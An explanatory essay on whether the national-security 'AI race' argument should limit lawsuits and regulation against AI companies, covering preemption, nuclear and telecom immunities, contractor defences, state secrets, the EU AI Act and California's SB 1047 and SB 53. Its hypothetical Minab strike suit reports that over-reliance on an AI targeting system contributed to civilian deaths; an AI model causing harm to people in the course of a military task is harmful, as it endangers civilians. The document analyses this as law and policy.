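# The AI Race Argument and Legal Accountability: Should National Security Limit Lawsuits and Regulation Against AI Companies?

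## What the race argument says and how it can limit legal claims

The race argument is roughly that rival states, above all China, will develop artificial intelligence (AI) with military uses whatever the United States does at home, so rules and lawsuits that slow American companies harm American security. American officials and technology companies have used it against antitrust bills, privacy bills, state AI safety laws, copyright claims and consumer-protection orders.

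The race argument can affect lawsuits because companies are developing AI, and customers, neighbours and competitors can sue them. Governments ran the nuclear arms race themselves, whereas the vast majority of AI breakthroughs come from industry, according to *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft that criticises the race argument. The same company may be training a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time), selling AI to the armed forces and defending a lawsuit from someone its product has hurt. If the company argues that the lawsuit endangers the country, a judge or a legislature has to decide how much weight to give that argument.

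### The argument step by step

Supporters rarely set the whole argument out in order. It needs five steps:

1. Military power will depend on AI.
2. Rival states will build the AI that matters whether or not the United States restrains its own companies.
3. American rules and lawsuits slow American companies down.
4. The lost speed costs the country more than the harm that those rules and lawsuits prevent.
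5. So the rules or the legal claims should yield.

President Trump gave an official version of the race argument in the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which he signed on 11 December. He wrote that the country is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that, to win, "United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." He told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and he asked his advisers to draft a federal statute that would override the state laws he objects to.

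OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, had made a company's version of the argument to the White House nine months earlier, in a letter of 13 March. Christopher Lehane, its vice president for global affairs, warned that state AI laws could bring compliance requirements that "may hinder our economic competitiveness and undermine our national security". He proposed that companies joining a voluntary federal scheme for testing and sharing information should receive liability protections, including preemption (the rule by which federal law overrides state law on the same subject) of state rules on the security of frontier models. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, submissions to the White House that spring converged on themes including federal preemption of state AI laws.

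Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims, so whether they are true doesn't depend on what anyone thinks the law should be. They may still be hard to check, and the claim about rivals is partly a forecast of what another government will do.

Supporters of the race argument differ in how narrowly they focus on military power. Courtney Manning, who leads an AI programme at the American Security Project, a think tank, calls the contest an arms race. Manning (2025), *Why Is AI a National Security Imperative?*, describes the danger that China surpasses the United States in computing power, energy, AI and weapons, and can then overcome American and allied defences. The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) makes a broader claim, that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic as well as military benefits. The difference matters in particular lawsuits. A suit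 over a consumer chatbot plainly affects the size of an ecosystem, but its connection to air defence is much less obvious, and anyone relying on the narrower military argument would have to explain that connection.

The claim about rivals also contains two ideas. The first is that China's pace does not depend on American restraint. The second is that American law cannot reach Chinese developers, so a limit binds only American companies. OpenAI relied heavily on the second idea, arguing that state laws are easier to enforce against domestic companies than against Chinese ones, and that Chinese developers probably have access to the same copyrighted data whatever American courts decide.

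According to Trump's order, a patchwork of 50 state regulatory regimes slows companies down by making compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Lawsuits slow them down in other ways: they cost money, take up managers' time, may force a company to hand over internal documents, and can end in a court order to stop doing something. Their main effect may be to make companies cautious before anyone has sued. Evidence that compliance paperwork delays a product therefore doesn't show that injury suits do.

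Step 4 mixes fact with value. How many months a law delays a developer and how many injuries it prevents are factual questions, at least in principle. How many injuries are worth accepting to save a month is a value judgement. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made a judgement of this kind in a January 2026 memo to commanders, which Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reproduces in part. He told them to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend. Hegseth was writing about military adoption, not lawsuits, but anyone who uses the race argument against a lawsuit has to make a similar comparison between the risks of delay and an injured person's claim.

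Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University who rejects the race argument, divides it into three assumptions in Abiri (2025), *Mutually Assured Deregulation*: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules greatly slow innovation, and that going faster without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. The first is easy to miss in the five steps. If a law delays an American company by three months, the delay matters to national security only if a three-month lead would still have been an advantage later.

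The argument concludes that the rules or claims should yield. This is a value judgement, and it does not follow automatically even if every earlier step is accepted. A government that thought speed essential could let a company carry on and still ensure that the people it harms are compensated, for instance through an indemnity, in which the government promises to pay damages the company would otherwise owe.

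### From antitrust to the AI Action Plan

The race argument is older than ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from an AI policy publication, traces American fears of losing the race back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Within a year, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese competitors.

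In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours tighter regulation of the industry, traced the argument through several areas of policy, of which antitrust was an early one. A photographer caught Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Sheryl Sandberg, then his deputy, made much the same point in 2019. In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the national-security dangers of antitrust bills in the House of Representatives. The group objected, among other things, that one bill would make American platforms share data with outside organisations, some of them foreign, and that another would restrict mergers by American companies while leaving foreign rivals free to buy. Twelve former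 senior defence officials then signed a similar letter. *Politico* reported that all twelve had ties to organisations with links to, or money from, the big technology companies.

When Congress considered a federal privacy bill in 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected that it could hinder American companies in a global AI race with China.

The AI Now Institute was most interested in how a sporadic talking point became an institutional position. Congress had set up a National Security Commission on AI under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. When it closed in 2021, Schmidt and the commission's director founded a private body with the same stated goals, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which recommended "non-regulatory approaches" to governing AI. But President Biden's 2021 order on competition took the opposite position, that the answer to foreign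 monopolies was more competition at home.

The institute calls the antitrust version of the argument cynical. Its examples show that companies that stood to gain from the argument made it early and often. The examples cannot show that the argument is wrong, since a company can profit from a true claim. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe the argument.

Fear of a race does not always lead to fewer rules. Under Biden, it led the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips from October 2022. These export controls held China back and also limited what American chipmakers could sell. Meanwhile, opponents of regulation continued to use the race as an argument against rules. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning Californians that a state AI safety bill would let China take the lead.

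The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made that version federal policy. The words "Winning the Race" appear on its title page, and three of Trump's senior advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the introduction. The White House asked federal agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to limit AI-related funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. On the same page as these requests, the plan says that Washington should not interfere with a state's right to pass "prudent" laws that do not unduly restrict innovation, though quotations often omit this reservation.

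One recommendation extends beyond regulation to enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. The plan calls for a review of every FTC investigation begun under Biden, to make sure that none advances "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also calls for a review of the commission's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, seeking to change or set aside those that burden AI too much. The race argument could therefore affect cases that had already ended. The plan does support some oversight. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and it calls for federal experts to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks.

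### Regulation, liability and who may sue

Much of the public debate does not distinguish between regulation and liability. Regulation sets duties in advance. For example, if a state requires developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, a developer breaks the law as soon as it releases an untested model. An official can then fine the developer, even if nobody is ever harmed.

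Liability requires a company to pay damages after a person who has suffered harm wins a claim against it in court. In an ordinary negligence case, that person must prove that the company owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others), that it failed in that duty, and that the failure caused the loss. Nobody has to tell the company beforehand which precautions to take, so it has more freedom but less certainty than it would under a detailed rule.

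Lawsuits and regulation partly overlap. A court may treat the breach of a safety regulation as evidence of negligence, and an injunction, a court order to stop or change an activity, governs future conduct much as a regulation does. But repealing a testing rule removes a protection from the general public, while barring a damages claim leaves particular people to bear losses they have already suffered.

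American law also has two layers. Congress makes federal law for the whole country, and each of the 50 states has its own legislature and courts. Most personal injury law is state law, much of it developed by judges, while copyright law is federal. For air pollution, the federal Clean Air Act sets requirements and states issue many of the permits. Where valid federal and state laws conflict, federal law wins. How to divide authority over AI between the two layers is disputed. *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Governors Association asked for federal rules on national risks, with states continuing to protect consumers, workers and children.

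Who may sue depends on the law. An injured person can bring an injury claim, and if the person dies, the family or estate usually can. A copyright owner can sue over copying. State attorneys general and federal agencies enforce many statutes, and only they can enforce some of them. Other statutes, such as the Clean Air Act, allow citizen suits, in which private people enforce the law against an alleged violator. In federal court, a private plaintiff must normally show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy, so a general objection to AI is not enough. Companies also sue, often to challenge government decisions.

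### Six routes to legal effect

American law has no general defence of international competition. A company cannot defeat a claim merely by showing that a Chinese developer would have done the same thing. To change the outcome of a case, the race argument has to work through a legislature or through some rule that courts already apply:

- Preemption: Congress can override state law on a subject, and if it chooses its words broadly enough it can displace state damages claims along with state regulations.
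- Immunity or a safe harbour: a legislature can bar a claim even when the company caused the harm and was at fault, or it can protect companies that meet stated conditions, such as passing a safety test.
- A broad reading of an existing defence: a court can stretch a rule such as fair use, the copyright defence that permits some unlicensed copying after a judge weighs four statutory factors, to cover what AI companies do.
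- Government intervention in a private suit: the Justice Department can ask to join the case, or can file a statement of interest, a brief that tells the court the government's view in a case to which it is not a party.
- Refusal of an injunction: a judge can find that a company is probably breaking the law and still decline to stop it, on the ground that an order would harm the public interest in national defence.
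- Judicial deference or secrecy: judges can accept officials' assessment of a security danger without examining it closely, or can keep evidence out of a case because disclosing it would endanger the country.

The effect on an injured person depends heavily on how the race argument limits their claim. If the company is immune, they recover nothing from it and bear the loss themselves unless someone else compensates them. If a judge only refuses an injunction, the activity continues, but they may still be able to claim damages. If evidence is kept secret, they could have a valid claim but no way to prove it.

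The routes also differ in who must act. Fair use, statements of interest, injunctions and secrecy need no vote in Congress, but a president cannot preempt state law simply by announcing a policy. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the preemption it wanted would require an act of Congress. Trump's order therefore works indirectly, through lawsuits, conditions on grants, requests to federal agencies to use powers they already have, and a draft statute. Such a statute looks harder to pass since the November 2026 elections. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes a new Congress that wants to regulate AI and a president who can veto what it passes.

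## Earlier laws that limited lawsuits for national security

Congress and the courts were limiting lawsuits on national-security grounds long before AI models were sold. Some of those limits came with a fund to pay injured people, while others left them without compensation. A company that cites a precedent for protecting AI developers should therefore have to explain which one it means.

### Price-Anderson: a cap with a fund behind it

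In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. The companies feared that one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not write policies large enough to cover it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957 and capped liability for accidents. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the cap helped encourage private investment. The Act's purpose was more commercial than military, but it resembles what some AI companies want, because the government needed a risky technology and limited what its builders could lose.

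The owner of each large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance, a figure that rose from $450 million at the start of 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counted 95 covered reactors, so this shared pool could provide about $15 billion, or $15.5 billion with the private insurance. A 5% surcharge allowed by the Act raises the total above $16 billion. The owners pay into the pool only after an accident, in annual instalments.

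The companies owe nothing above that total. Congress has promised to do whatever is necessary to compensate the public fully, but a future Congress would have to vote for the money. A severe accident could test that promise. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has passed ten trillion yen, several times the American limit.

In return, injured people know that insurance exists, and if the commission declares a sufficiently serious accident, they don't have to prove that the operator was negligent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. In the early years, the government also took on much of the risk through an indemnity of up to $500 million on top of the private insurance then available. The industry pool later replaced that indemnity for commercial reactors.

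An AI company that wants a liability cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act would therefore have to carry insurance and probably help pay for its competitors' accidents.

### The telephone companies

The law protected telephone companies from lawsuits much more than it protected the nuclear industry, and it did much less for their customers than for victims of nuclear accidents. In December 2005 the *New York Times* reported that President George W. Bush had allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to eavesdrop without warrants, with help from telephone companies. Customers filed dozens of suits. The first against a telephone company was *Hepting v. AT&T*, and in 2006 a federal judge in San Francisco rejected arguments that secrecy required dismissing it.

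Two years later Congress ended the suits by statute. The US Code's *Procedures for implementing statutory defenses* (2018) requires a court to dismiss a civil action against anyone for assisting an intelligence agency if the Attorney General certifies that one of several conditions holds, such as that a court order required the assistance. For the surveillance programme of 2001 to 2007, it was enough that officials had told the company in writing that the president had authorised the activity and that it was lawful. The company did not have to show that the surveillance was lawful.

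The Attorney General could also certify that the company had given no assistance. A judge could read the classified parts of a certification in private, but could reject it only if substantial evidence did not support it. The judge could not announce which condition applied, so a customer could lose the case without learning whether the company had given any assistance.

Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed the certifications as soon as the law passed, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Telecoms Celebrate New Year with End to TSP Lawsuits*. The customers then challenged the statute, arguing that Congress had handed its own power to the Attorney General and interfered with the courts. In *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, unanimously rejected the challenge in 33 suits. According to Willamette Law Online (2011),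 they found that Congress had given the Attorney General adequate guidance, and that judges were still deciding the cases even though they had to defer to the certification.

Congress had left customers free to sue the government. The court upheld the immunity partly for that reason, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group whose lawyers represented the customers. On the same day, the Ninth Circuit revived a suit against the NSA, *Jewel v. NSA*. But Levine (2011) reported for Reuters that the Justice Department could still ask a judge to dismiss it because of state secrets.

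After losing their claims against the companies, the customers could still sue the government, but that claim failed too. The government invoked secrecy, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling against the customers because they could not prove with admissible evidence that the NSA had collected their communications. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

### Section 707: protection for companies that obey orders

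The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to letting a president create an immunity by announcing one. Congress granted the immunity in advance, and the president triggers it by issuing orders under the Act, which can require companies to put defence work ahead of other customers. Under section 707, reproduced in the US Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* (2019), nobody is liable for damages or penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

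Section 707 of the Defense Production Act applies most clearly to broken contracts. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted that the Act could excuse the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, because orders for the Vietnam War had come first. The airline's loss resulted from what the government had asked the manufacturer to do. It is much less clear whether section 707 also blocks claims by people made ill by a product the government ordered.

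The litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, raised that problem but did not resolve it. Veterans blamed a toxic contaminant for their illnesses and sued the manufacturers, which had produced the herbicide under government orders. The manufacturers settled in 1984 for $180 million. Two of them then asked the government to reimburse them, arguing in part that section 707 showed that Congress meant to protect them from loss. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused because section 707 gives companies immunity from lawsuits but does not require the government to repay a company that has settled one.

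About 52,000 veterans or their survivors received an average of roughly $3,800 each from the settlement. Some veterans whose illnesses appeared later filed new suits, but the manufacturers won in 2008 through the government contractor defence. Congress has made it easier for exposed veterans to claim disability benefits, so many of them have received most of their compensation from taxpayers rather than the manufacturers.

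Section 707 was in the news again in February 2026, when President Trump found in *Executive Order 14387* (2026) that national defence depended on domestic supplies of elemental phosphorus and of herbicides based on glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. Phosphorus is used in smoke and incendiary devices and to make glyphosate. According to the order, the United States has only one phosphorus producer and imports more than six million kilograms a year. Trump told the Secretary of Agriculture to secure the supply without putting any domestic producer's "corporate viability" at risk.

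Farm Policy News' *Trump Signs Order Protecting Glyphosate, Phosphorus Production* (2026) carried a report that the order gives legal immunity to domestic producers that comply with federal directives. That is correct, but the order confers "all immunity provided for in section 707", so it adds nothing to what Congress had already granted. To claim this immunity, a producer would still have to connect the injury to its compliance.

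That requirement matters because many people have sued over Roundup, claiming that it gave them cancer and that the label should have warned them. The order dates from February 2026, so it cannot have caused harm from earlier spraying. For later exposure, the producer could argue that it made the product under an order, so the injury resulted "indirectly" from compliance. An injured user would answer that no order required the producer to leave a warning off the label. I expect, but am not certain, that courts would disagree about how broadly to read "indirectly."

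Section 707 also has no expiry date. Most of the Act's powers, by contrast, were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters, so the immunity would apply in fewer situations.

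For AI, the distinction between an order and general encouragement is important. If a president used the Act to make a developer give the armed forces priority, another customer who lost access to computing power would probably have no claim for damages. But a person injured by the developer's consumer chatbot would have a strong argument that nobody ordered the company to design the chatbot that way.

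### Contractors who followed instructions

Judges have created other protections that no statute expressly grants. The best known comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, as the government's contract required. The Supreme Court reasoned that people cannot sue the government for its choice of military design, and that letting them sue the supplier over the same design would interfere with that choice. The Court also reasoned that suppliers would pass the cost of such suits back to the government.

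The resulting government contractor defence has three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

A supplier that meets all three conditions owes the injured person nothing for harm caused by the design. The third condition exists because a supplier could otherwise avoid liability by hiding dangers it knew about. A family like the pilot's may receive military benefits, but the defence provides no compensation.

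The defence generally does not cover products that the government buys off the shelf. The Court in *Boyle* gave the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and also include a safety feature that state law requires. The two duties do not conflict, so the injured person can sue.

In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), a federal appeals court in Washington went much further. Iraqis had sued two companies that supplied interpreters and interrogators to the US military, alleging abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison. The court ruled 2–1 that state injury claims are barred when a contractor is "integrated into combatant activities" under the military's command. The companies did not have to show that anyone had ordered the alleged abuse. The majority relied on an exception that preserves the government's immunity from lawsuits over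 wartime combat, and reasoned that ordinary injury law should not apply on the battlefield.

In April 2026, the Supreme Court removed much of that protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Fluor, a military contractor, was responsible for supervising an Afghan worker at Bagram Airfield who turned out to be a Taliban operative. He built a bomb on the base, partly with tools he did not need for his job, and killed five people in 2016. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who confronted him, suffered permanent brain injuries. The Army found that Fluor was primarily responsible and had violated its instructions.

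The lower courts had nevertheless thrown out Hencely's claim, using the rule from *Saleh*. The Supreme Court reinstated it by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only where the government directed the specific conduct at issue in the suit. The Court also restated a rule from *Yearsley* (1940), which protects a contractor that does exactly what the government validly authorised. Neither rule protected Fluor, because Hencely was suing over conduct that the Army had not authorised.

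Justice Samuel Alito made the best argument for a broader bar on lawsuits in his dissent. He warned that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, so its lawyers might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders, and a jury might judge wartime decisions. That is a real drawback, even in a case that starts with a contractor's own mistake. The ruling may also cost the government money. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to reconsider their risks and prices.

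Still, the majority's answer makes it harder to argue that courts should use the race argument to block lawsuits generally. Thomas acknowledged that injuries in a war zone might be a good subject for Congress, but he denied that judges could bar all such suits on their own. If a wartime attack on an American base does not by itself displace state injury law, it is hard to see how peacetime competition with China could.

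### When the evidence is secret

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military aircraft crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The aircraft had been testing secret equipment. The Supreme Court let the government withhold the report, establishing the modern state secrets privilege.

To invoke the state secrets privilege, the head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and then make a formal claim. A judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The claimant's need for the evidence affects how closely the judge examines the government's claim, but once the judge finds that the danger exists, no amount of need can overcome the privilege. The case may continue with other evidence, but the judge may dismiss it if the claimant cannot prove the claim, or the defendant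 cannot defend itself fairly, without the secret.

The privilege belongs to the government, but a private company can benefit from it. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had planned flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit dismissed their suit, six to five, after the government intervened and claimed the privilege. The majority thought that even a defence based on public facts would risk exposing secrets. It noted that the government or Congress could still choose to compensate the men, though neither had to.

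*Reynolds* is a reason for caution because judges who had not read the accident report accepted the government's account of the danger of disclosing it. The widows settled for a total of $170,000. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and little, if anything, about the secret equipment.

### The Minab school strike and Maven

An attack in Iran shows how these rules could combine against someone with a claim over military AI. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles struck an elementary school in Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, cites various reports that put the death toll between 150 and 175, including at least 123 children.

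The cause of the strike remains in dispute. Bloomberg reported that, according to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and excessive reliance on AI had contributed. The AI was Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir to help the military identify targets. The headline of a French summary of Bloomberg's report, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, attributes the strike to Palantir's AI, but the text supports only the claim that over-reliance on Maven was one contributing factor.

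Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon could help settle the matter by publishing its review. In July, Mabourakh (2026) criticised the Pentagon for withholding a finished investigation in *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done*. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026).

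Suppose the parents of a child who died there sued Palantir in an American court. They would have little chance against the United States itself, because the statute that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes both claims that arise from wartime combat and claims that arise in a foreign country. They would have a better chance against Palantir, as the supplier, but still not a very good one.

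The closest precedent also involves Iranian civilians and a computerised weapons system. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iran Air passenger jet, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit dismissed both claims. It reasoned that injury law imposes no duty of care towards people the military directs force against in combat, and that suits against the manufacturers would create such a duty indirectly.

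The parents could use *Hencely* to argue that *Koohi* went too far, but they would have to separate Palantir's conduct from the military's. Officers chose the target and launched the missiles, so an argument that the strike itself was unreasonable would challenge a military decision and probably fail. An argument about the software would have a better chance. The parents might allege, for instance, that Maven displayed an old image without making its age clear, though no public evidence establishes that it did.

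Palantir would then invoke *Boyle*. The company would have a strong defence if the Pentagon had approved a precise specification for how the system displays images, and if Palantir had followed it and disclosed the dangers it knew of. If the Pentagon had asked only for a system that finds targets quickly, and left the display to Palantir, the software would be more like the air conditioner. This is harder to decide for software than for a helicopter hatch, because a supplier may change software often, and officers may ask for changes without writing a formal specification. The court would need to know which version was running that day and who had approved it.

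Even without any special defence, the parents would have to prove fault and causation. Reports of over-reliance help them less than it may seem. Palantir could say that the military misused a working product, fed it old intelligence and cut the staff who should have caught the mistake. The parents could reply that a careful designer expects busy people to trust a computer too much, and builds in warnings. There may also be a second supplier to consider: Maven reportedly ran Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive reported in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web (June 2026), in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

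The Pentagon or its suppliers hold nearly all the evidence that would answer these questions. The parents would want the targeting records, the contract and the unpublished review, and the government could claim that each contains state secrets. The widows in *Reynolds* faced the same problem when the government withheld the accident report. A court might also apply Iranian law to the injury, or decide that the whole dispute is for the political branches to resolve.

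The families' best chance of compensation may be a settlement between governments rather than a lawsuit. In 1996, eight years after the attack, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died on the Iran Air flight. The payment was part of a settlement with Iran's government, in which the United States did not admit legal liability, and it depended on negotiations that the families did not control.

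### The European Union's exclusion for military use

The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, also has a national security exemption, but it depends on a system's purpose. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems that are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a government or a private company.

The word "exclusively" limits the Act's military exemption. Under the Act's introductory text, a system on the market for both military and civilian purposes is covered by the Act, although its military use remains exempt. A company's defence contracts therefore do not exempt its consumer products. If an army lends a targeting system to the police for law enforcement, the Act applies to that use, and the police must make sure that the system complies.

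This exclusion also differs from an immunity because it lifts the Act's regulatory duties, such as testing and record-keeping for high-risk systems, and leaves any right to damages to other law. The Act would therefore not apply to a European version of Maven used only by armed forces, and the families of people it helped to kill would have to seek a remedy under other law. But the developer of a general chatbot would still have to follow the Act when selling it to the public, even if the same model also helped an army choose its targets.

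## State AI safety laws and federal attempts to override them

The United States has no federal equivalent of the European AI Act, so the states have written most American law specific to AI. By July 2025 they had nearly 100 AI laws and about 1,000 pending proposals, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Many of the laws cover matters such as deepfakes and robocalls. A few regulate the companies that train frontier models, and opponents have used the race argument against such laws since 2024, when California nearly adopted a strict one.

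### SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and expensively modified versions of those models. It aimed to prevent "critical harm". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from a model acting with little human oversight; and other similarly serious harms.

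Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released it. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

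Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaching these duties. If a breach killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later breach. For a model at the cost threshold, that means about $10 million and then $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and an injunction. The bill gave injured people no new right to sue but preserved their existing rights, including ordinary negligence claims. It also voided contract terms that would shift a developer's liability under the bill to customers.

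OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter dated 21 August. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of AI's importance for "U.S. competitiveness and national security". He argued that a federal framework would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China".

Kwon argued from expertise as well as speed. He said that federal agencies know much more about weapons of mass destruction than a state attorney general does, and warned that states would compete with them for the few available specialists. He predicted that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He accepted that states could legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring.

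The argument about expertise is the better one. A state office without access to classified information probably couldn't judge whether a model gives meaningful help with a nerve agent. But that would be a reason for federal regulation even if China had no AI industry. The race argument depends on the claim about speed, and Kwon gave little evidence for it. He did not name a safety duty that would delay a model or estimate the length of the delay.

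Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is slightly unfair, since Kwon objected to giving enforcement to state bodies, but Wiener was right that OpenAI had not criticised the safety duties. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* reported that two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, were "disappointed but not surprised" by the company's position.

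Kwon also left out an exception important to any national-security objection. SB 1047's safety duties did not apply where they would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a developer's contract with the federal government. The exception did not cover the same model's civilian uses, so it resembled the European exclusion for military systems.

Kwon also cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as evidence that the federal government was already dealing with the risks, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

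Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions. He worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but did not mention China. He thought California had a role in regulating AI's national-security implications, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

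The race argument may still have influenced the outcome. Members of California's congressional delegation had urged Newsom to veto the bill, and his public letter may not have given all his reasons. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

### What California passed instead

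Exactly a year after the veto, a second bill by Wiener, SB 53, became law. It followed a report from a group of experts that Newsom had convened. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
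|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Must be public, but the law sets no particular standard |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to carry it out | No such duty |
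| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Money | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

California's legislature dropped almost everything that would have let the state stop a model's release. Under SB 53, a large developer must still follow the plan it publishes, and it breaks the law if it conceals a reportable incident or makes certain false statements about its risks. But a developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it has probably complied. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Legislators removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty to meet objections.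 Anthropic, which develops frontier models, supported the bill.

SB 53 also provides no damages for injured people. Only the Attorney General can sue under its penalty clause, and only for a civil penalty (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The law could still indirectly help someone with a negligence claim, because a lawyer could compare the company's conduct with its public promises.

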